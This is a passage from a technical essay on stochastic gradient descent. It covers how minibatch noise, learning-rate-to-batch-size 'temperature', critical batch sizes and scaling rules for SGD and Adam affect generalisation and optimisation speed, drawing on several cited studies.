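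Geiping and colleagues also added the penalty to the SGD baseline, a control that is more informative about ordinary training. If the penalty were just a good general regulariser, it should have helped SGD too, but accuracy rose only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. They infer that SGD already has the bias that the penalty adds. This is reasonable, though a network near its best possible accuracy would also gain little. The results on larger networks are slight evidence against the inference, since the full-batch recipe did better than SGD there.

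Another comparison separates minibatches from chance. SGD with the same batches in the same order every epoch still reached 95.25%. Batch normalisation seems to explain most of the small loss, because with group normalisation the fixed order gave 94.4% and shuffling 94.6%. The benefit of minibatches therefore does not require random sampling. SGD with independent draws matched SGD with shuffling, at 95.70% each, which again suggests that shuffling is not the source of the benefit. (All these runs used random augmentation.)

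Full-batch training does fail in some cases, which defenders of noise can cite. Geiping and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work on convex losses for which SGD generalises well far sooner than full-batch descent. SGD also beat full-batch descent in the two-dimensional problem of Lan and colleagues. In that problem, the full-batch gradients are smaller around the false minimum than around the good one, so a penalty on the full gradient would favour the wrong solution. SGD spent most of its time where the gradient covariance was small. But Lan and colleagues did not compare SGD with a full-batch method that penalises the covariance, so their result shows that information about the covariance is useful, and noise is only one way to supply it.

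Geiping and colleagues also warn that a deterministic process can look random. Full-batch descent with large steps may move chaotically, and a statistical model might then describe it well. Their experiments remove sampling noise but do not show whether chaos has some of the same effects.

### The cost of doing without noise

The full-batch recipe makes ten times as many passes over the data as the SGD baseline, and the penalty requires a second gradient computation on each pass. It therefore needs about 20 times as much gradient computation to reach the same accuracy, or 200 times on the enlarged dataset. With the penalty on blocks of 128, one run took over three hours on eight graphics processors, and exact differentiation would have taken almost nine. Geiping and colleagues do not recommend the method in practice. The extra computation doesn't weaken their conclusion that minibatch noise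 isn't necessary for generalisation, but it does mean that the training method needing the least computation already includes that noise.

When each example appears only once, saving computation may be the only benefit of small batches. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps, using a ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images, a ConvNeXt on ImageNet and a small GPT-2 language model on web text. With repeated passes over a limited dataset, larger batches led at first but ended with worse test results than smaller ones. In a single pass, larger batches stayed ahead throughout. (For ImageNet, ten epochs with augmentation stood in for a single pass.)

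When they raised the batch size partway through a single-pass run, the loss quickly dropped and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, in some cases with a delay, so the earlier noise had left no lasting benefit or harm. The implicit penalty should also act during a single pass, since Smith and colleagues derived it for one epoch. Its value for generalisation therefore seems to depend on repeated passes over the same examples, when a network can overfit them.

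## Where temperature predicts the result and where it stops

In most of the image classifiers described so far, $\epsilon/B$ predicted test accuracy well at small and moderate batch sizes but often failed at large ones. The batch size at which it starts to fail depends on how steep the loss is, how noisy the gradients are and how much data the network has to fit. Language models raise a further problem because they usually train on each example only once and so have little opportunity to overfit.

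### Two limits on the learning rate

An epoch covers $NT$ units of SDE time, so a run of $E$ epochs covers $ENT$ units. Take a direction with curvature $\lambda$, in which the weight starts at a distance $\omega_0$ from the minimum and the gradient noise has variance $\sigma^2$ per example. For small steps, the average loss in this direction at the end of the run is about

$$\tfrac12\lambda\,\omega_0^2\,e^{-2\lambda ENT}+\frac{T\sigma^2}{4}.$$

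The first term comes from the distance still to cover and falls as $T$ rises. The second comes from the noise and grows with $T$. The batch size $B$ appears only through $T$, so for a given number of epochs the same temperature is best at every batch size, and the best learning rate grows in proportion to $B$.

This growth has to stop near $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, because training diverges at higher learning rates. Smith and colleagues called training noise-dominated when noise determines the best learning rate and curvature-dominated when this stability limit does. Suppose the best temperature is 0.002 and $\lambda_{\max}=2$, so that $\epsilon$ must stay below 1:

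| Batch size | $\epsilon$ needed for the best temperature | Highest temperature within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.26 | 0.0078 |
| 512 | 1.02 | 0.0020 |
| 2,048 | 4.1 | 0.0005 |
| 8,192 | 16.4 | 0.0001 |

Above a batch size of about 500, no stable learning rate gives the best temperature.

Smith and colleagues found this pattern when they trained the 16-4 Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. Without momentum, the best learning rate was proportional to $B$ up to about 512 and constant beyond that. Test accuracy and final training loss barely changed up to the same batch size, then got worse. The change was sharper than they had expected.

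Momentum made no difference at small batch sizes when the effective learning rate $\epsilon/(1-m)$ was the same. Above a batch size of 512, runs with momentum could use higher effective learning rates and did better. They could use higher rates because, in a quadratic bowl with curvature $\lambda$, momentum raises the stability limit on $\epsilon/(1-m)$ from $2/\lambda$ to $\frac{2(1+m)}{(1-m)\lambda}$, which is 19 times as high at $m=0.9$.

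The boundary also depends on how long training lasts. A very short run may be curvature-dominated at every batch size, and an extremely long one may be noise-dominated at every batch size below $N$. With a carefully tuned schedule, curvature can limit the learning rate early in a run and noise later.

Bounds on how fast SGD converges on convex losses predict these two regimes without involving test data, so the regimes alone are not evidence that noise improves generalisation. The argument that it does depends on the separate comparison at equal numbers of steps.

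### Gradient and noise in normalised networks

Li, Malladi and Arora derived a condition that one can check while training networks with normalisation layers. It applies in the idealised case where multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the weight vector.

With weight decay of strength $\rho$ and a minibatch gradient $g$, an SGD step takes the weights to $(1-\epsilon\rho)\omega-\epsilon g$. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem

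$$\lVert\omega_{i+1}\rVert^2=(1-\epsilon\rho)^2\lVert\omega_i\rVert^2+\epsilon^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2 .$$

In time the average squared length settles at some value $R$. Let $G$ be the average of $\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2$ at that stage, and let $S$ be the average of $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma/B$, the total variance of the minibatch gradient. The balance is then

$$\underbrace{\rho\,(2-\epsilon\rho)\,R=\epsilon\,(G+S)}_{\text{SGD}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{2\rho R=\epsilon\,S}_{\text{SDE}} .$$

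The product $\epsilon\rho$ is tiny in practice, so the important difference is the term $G$. A smooth path can curve to stay at the same distance from the origin, whereas a finite step follows a straight line and ends slightly further out. Noise lengthens the weight vector in both cases. If $G$ is as large as $S$, the squared length is about twice as large under SGD as under an SDE with the same $G$ and $S$. The same learning rate then produces smaller relative changes in the weights under SGD.

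The SDE is therefore a good model only if the squared gradient is small compared with its variance. If $R$, $G$ and $S$ each agree between SGD and the SDE to within a factor $q$, then $S/G$ must be at least $1/(q^2-1)$. For $q=\sqrt2$, the variance must be at least as large as the squared gradient.

The same argument limits the linear scaling rule. Multiplying both $\epsilon$ and $B$ by $k$ divides the variance by about $k$ but doesn't shrink the full gradient. If primes mark the values in the larger run, the SGD balance gives

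$$\frac{R'}{R}\approx\frac{k\,(G'+S')}{G+S}.$$

For the rule to work to within a factor $q$, $R'$ can be at most $qR$, and $G'$ must be at least $G/q$. Together these require

$$k\le q^2\Big(1+\frac{S}{G}\Big).$$

All the quantities on the right-hand side come from the smaller-batch run. If the gradient variance in a run with $B=128$ is four times the squared gradient, then $q=\sqrt2$ gives $k\le10$, so the largest usable batch size is 1,280.

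To test the prediction, Li and colleagues adapted PreResNet-32 and VGG-19 so that the loss did not depend on the length of the weight vector. They trained with an initial learning rate of 0.8 and measured $G$ and $S$ on the plateau before the first learning-rate reduction. They counted the rule as failing when the final test error was more than 20% above the lowest test error. For PreResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, they predicted failure at a batch size of 1,024, where the SVAG simulation also departed from SGD. The predicted limit was close to the observed one across the networks and datasets they tested.

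That is better than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem proves that the rule must fail above the limit but not that it works below it. The choice of $q=\sqrt2$ is empirical, and the derivation assumes that training reaches a plateau.

When variance dominates in the smaller run, the predicted limit is about $2\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma/\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2$, twice the batch size at which the two parts of the finite-step penalty are equal. So we can't use the point where the linear scaling rule breaks down to decide between the two theories either.

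### A perceptron with three regimes

Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, derived a limit that explicitly contains the size of the training set, unlike the limits above. They analysed a perceptron, a linear classifier, trained on $N$ examples with $d$ input coordinates each. The correct label is the sign of the first coordinate, $x_1$, and the other coordinates are Gaussian noise. The density of examples near the decision boundary is proportional to $|x_1|^{\chi}$, so a small $\chi$ means many borderline cases and a hard task.

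The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example once the output has the right sign and exceeds a margin $\kappa$. Training starts from zero weights at a constant learning rate and ends when the perceptron fits every example. The argument has four steps:

1. Gradient noise lengthens the part of the weight vector that acts on irrelevant coordinates, $w_\perp$, and the loss pulls it back. Its length settles at a value proportional to $T$.
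2. To classify an example correctly, the useful weight $w_1$ has to outweigh the random contribution of $w_\perp$. This is hardest for the example with the smallest $|x_1|$.
3. Among $N$ examples, the smallest $|x_1|$ is typically of order $N^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=1/(1+\chi)$. So $w_1$ has to grow to about $T N^{\gamma}$.
4. The first step alone takes $w_1$ to a value proportional to $\epsilon=TB$. If $B$ is much larger than $N^{\gamma}$, that first step already overshoots the value that $w_1$ would otherwise reach at the end of training.

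The critical batch size, above which temperature no longer determines the outcome, is therefore proportional to $N^{\gamma}$. With $\chi=1$ this is $\sqrt N$, so four times as much data doubles it. Ignoring constants, the three regimes are:

| Regime | Conditions | What determines the final $w_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated | $T\gg\kappa$ and $B\ll N^{\gamma}$ | $T N^{\gamma}$ |
| First-step-dominated | $\epsilon\gg\kappa N^{\gamma}$ and $B\gg N^{\gamma}$ | $\epsilon$ alone |
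| Gradient descent | $T\ll\kappa$ for small batches, $\epsilon\ll\kappa N^{\gamma}$ for large ones | the margin and the data |

In the gradient-descent regime, the noise is so weak that reaching the margin is harder than overcoming $w_\perp$, and neither $\epsilon$ nor $B$ matters much.

The first-step regime differs from the curvature-dominated one because the hinge loss is piecewise linear. Large steps move the weights elsewhere, but they do not make training diverge as they do on a bowl-shaped loss.

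Sclocchi and Wyart write that $T$ "is not a thermodynamic quantity", because training generally does not reach thermal equilibrium. In the perceptron, for example, the irrelevant weights settle at a length set by $T$, but the useful weight keeps growing until the model fits every example, and then training stops. Temperature still sets the scale of the final weights, even though they do not follow a Gibbs distribution.

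A higher temperature doesn't necessarily lower this perceptron's test error. With $\chi=1$, full-batch training in the first-step regime gave the lowest test error, because one large step on all the data points in nearly the right direction. The model explains when $\epsilon/B$ determines the weights, but whether those weights generalise better depends on the task.

### The three regimes in deep networks

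Sclocchi and Wyart looked for the same regimes in two deep networks, again with the hinge loss and a constant learning rate. A fully connected network with five hidden layers classified MNIST digits as even or odd, and a convolutional network classified CIFAR-10 images as animals or not. They measured alignment instead of $w_1$. Alignment is the average, over test images, of the network's output multiplied by the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$).

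With a very small margin, all three regimes appeared in both networks, and the test error changed with them. In the large-batch regime of the fully connected network, alignment reached its final value within a few steps, while with small batches it grew slowly throughout training. This supports the mechanism well, although the perceptron needs only one step.

On MNIST, the critical batch size grew roughly as $N^{0.2}$, where $N$ is the number of training images, so doubling it would take about 32 times as many images. That exponent corresponds to $\chi\approx4$, and the estimate for CIFAR-10 was $\chi\approx1.5$. An independent study of kernel regression had found 6 for MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, so the agreement is rough for the first and close for the second.

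With a large margin, the network's output has to grow considerably before it can fit any example, and the first step no longer explains what happens at large batch sizes. On MNIST, the critical batch size still grew with the training set size $N$, roughly as $N^{0.4}$. In the CIFAR-10 network, stopping training early removed most of the dependence of test error on $\epsilon$ and $B$, so noise there seems to have acted much like early stopping.

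Weight decay, which most image classifiers use, also weakens the effect of the first step. In the perceptron, it eventually brought large-batch runs back to the noise-dominated path. The exact boundary may therefore not apply to ordinary training, but because it depends on the amount of data, a batch size that is safe on one dataset may be too large on a smaller one.

### Training that sees each example once

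All of these limits concern networks trained on the same data many times. Language models usually train on a very large body of text in a single pass. Before each update, the loss on the new batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text, so training loss and test loss are nearly equal. If the network hardly memorises anything, noise can't improve generalisation by preventing memorisation.

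Noise might still help by leading training into a better valley of the loss surface. Vyas and colleagues call this possibility a "fork in the road". Their alternative is the "golden path", on which SGD follows the same route as noiseless gradient descent, but less efficiently. They mean a route through functions and losses, not weights, since two networks can compute the same function with very different weights.

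These experiments favour the golden path over a fork in the road, which should have left lasting differences. Early noise had no lasting effect once the batch size was raised. Lowering the batch size partway through a run raised the loss at once, and the loss then followed the curve of a run that had been noisy from the start, in one case after a delay. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also made similar predictions once the noise levels were equal.

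Their comparison used equal numbers of steps, so runs with larger batches used more data. In a single pass this is still a fair test of noise, because the extra examples only make each gradient more accurate.

Minibatch noise brought no benefit in these single-pass experiments, though it could have. Weight decay improved some of the runs, so a regulariser can help even without a gap between training and test loss.

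### Small batches and optimisation speed

Practitioners usually have a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than steps, so small batches can do better simply because they allow more updates. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. They tuned four optimisers separately at each batch size. All four did best with a batch of one sequence. Their results were similar at that size, and the differences grew with batch size.

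Even SGD without momentum was competitive at a batch size of one. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it matched AdamW with batches of 512, although the AdamW run used standard settings without further tuning. In a 124-million-parameter model, where the researchers tuned the learning rate for every optimiser, SGD was slightly worse.

Marek and colleagues attribute the advantage of small batches to optimisation. With small steps, an optimiser needs to predict the loss only close to the current weights, while large steps require a more sophisticated optimiser that can predict it further away. This doesn't contradict the results of Vyas and colleagues, because at equal tokens a run with a batch size of 1 takes 512 times as many steps as a run with a batch size of 512. If the noise itself were beneficial, small batches should still have had an advantage at equal steps.

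*Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) compared both budgets. At a fixed number of tokens, SGD with momentum matched Adam at small batch sizes but fell further behind as the batches grew. With more steps at the same batch size, SGD caught up, and in a one-billion-parameter model it beat Adam after 850,000 steps with batches of 16. Large batches therefore make SGD slow on these models, but they don't lead it to a solution it can't recover from.

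They put the critical batch size of SGD close to 1, meaning that larger batches hardly increase its progress per step. SGD on these models thus seems to be in the curvature-limited regime at nearly every batch size, so the linear scaling rule would apply only over a small range.

Adam gains more from large batches. Srećković and colleagues illustrate this with SignSGD, in which every step moves each weight by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down. If the average gradient is $\bar g$ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ per example, the average movement is

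$$\epsilon\,\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{2}}\;\frac{\bar g}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where erf is the error function, which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1. For $\bar g/\sigma=0.01$ this gives:

| Batch size | Steps in the right direction | Average movement per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | $0.008\,\epsilon$ |
| 100 | 54.0% | $0.080\,\epsilon$ |
| 10,000 | 84.1% | $0.68\,\epsilon$ |
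| 1,000,000 | 100% | $1.00\,\epsilon$ |

A batch with a hundred times as many examples gives ten times the progress, until the estimated sign of the gradient is almost always right. SGD doesn't gain in this way, because a larger batch reduces only the scatter in its updates.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found a similar pattern in language, image, genomic and molecular data. With a fixed number of training examples, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the network, and in some cases there was no crossover. On the human genome, Adam was better even with a batch size of one, while a ResNet-50 on the large image dataset ImageNet-21K did better with SGD even with a batch size of 65,536.

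Their main results concern training loss, and their validation results for one language model and one image classifier follow the same trend. They also trained a language model for 80 epochs on ten million tokens, where both optimisers could bring the training loss close to zero. In a single pass over a billion tokens, SGD still trailed the other optimiser at a batch size of 1,024. This shows that the optimisers differ in speed, but it doesn't show which of the many solutions that fit the training data perfectly would do better on new text.

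### The scaling rule for Adam

Adam's square-root rule comes from the way Adam divides each gradient component by its recent typical size. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* derives the rule first for RMSprop, a simpler relative of Adam. Suppose that noise dominates the gradient, so that the typical size is about $\sigma/\sqrt B$. After $k$ steps, a weight has moved by

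$$\text{an average of }\;k\,\epsilon\,\sqrt B\;\frac{\bar g}{\sigma},\qquad\text{with a variance of }\;k\,\epsilon^2 .$$

Both stay the same for a new batch size only if $\epsilon$ grows as $\sqrt B$ and the number of steps falls as $1/B$, which keeps the number of epochs constant. The quantity to hold fixed is therefore $\epsilon/\sqrt B$ rather than $\epsilon/B$.

The running average of squared gradients also needs adjusting. It keeps a fraction $\beta_2$ of its previous value at each step, so it covers about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps. $1-\beta_2$ has to grow in proportion to the batch size $B$ for the average to cover the same number of examples.

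Like the linear rule, the square-root rule depends on strong noise. If the full gradient is much larger than the noise, no SDE of this kind exists for RMSprop. Even with strong noise, the continuous description depends on how the settings change together as the steps shrink. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a range of possible scalings and focuses on two, only one of which agrees with the square-root rule. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues warn against deriving a rule from the SDE alone. They prefer to choose a rule that preserves a useful quantity, such as the final loss level. For SGD, this approach gives the linear rule again.

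Language-model experiments support adjusting the memory more clearly than they support the square root. Marek and colleagues recommend keeping the half-life of the running average constant in tokens, so $\beta_2=0.95$ at a batch size of 512 becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of one. In an earlier study by Lechao Xiao, which kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95, batches of 16 and 32 did worse than batches of 128 and 256. The difference disappeared when Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment with adjusted values, so the apparent harm from small batches had come from keeping $\beta_2$ fixed.

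The best learning rate, however, grew by a factor of only about 3 between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, where the square-root rule predicts 32. One possible reason is that Adam also averages the gradient, and Marek and colleagues found that the usual memory of that average, measured in steps, worked well at every batch size. Matching the SDE exactly would have required changing that memory too. The best learning rate at a batch size of one is also poorly determined, because the loss was nearly the same across the whole range they tried.
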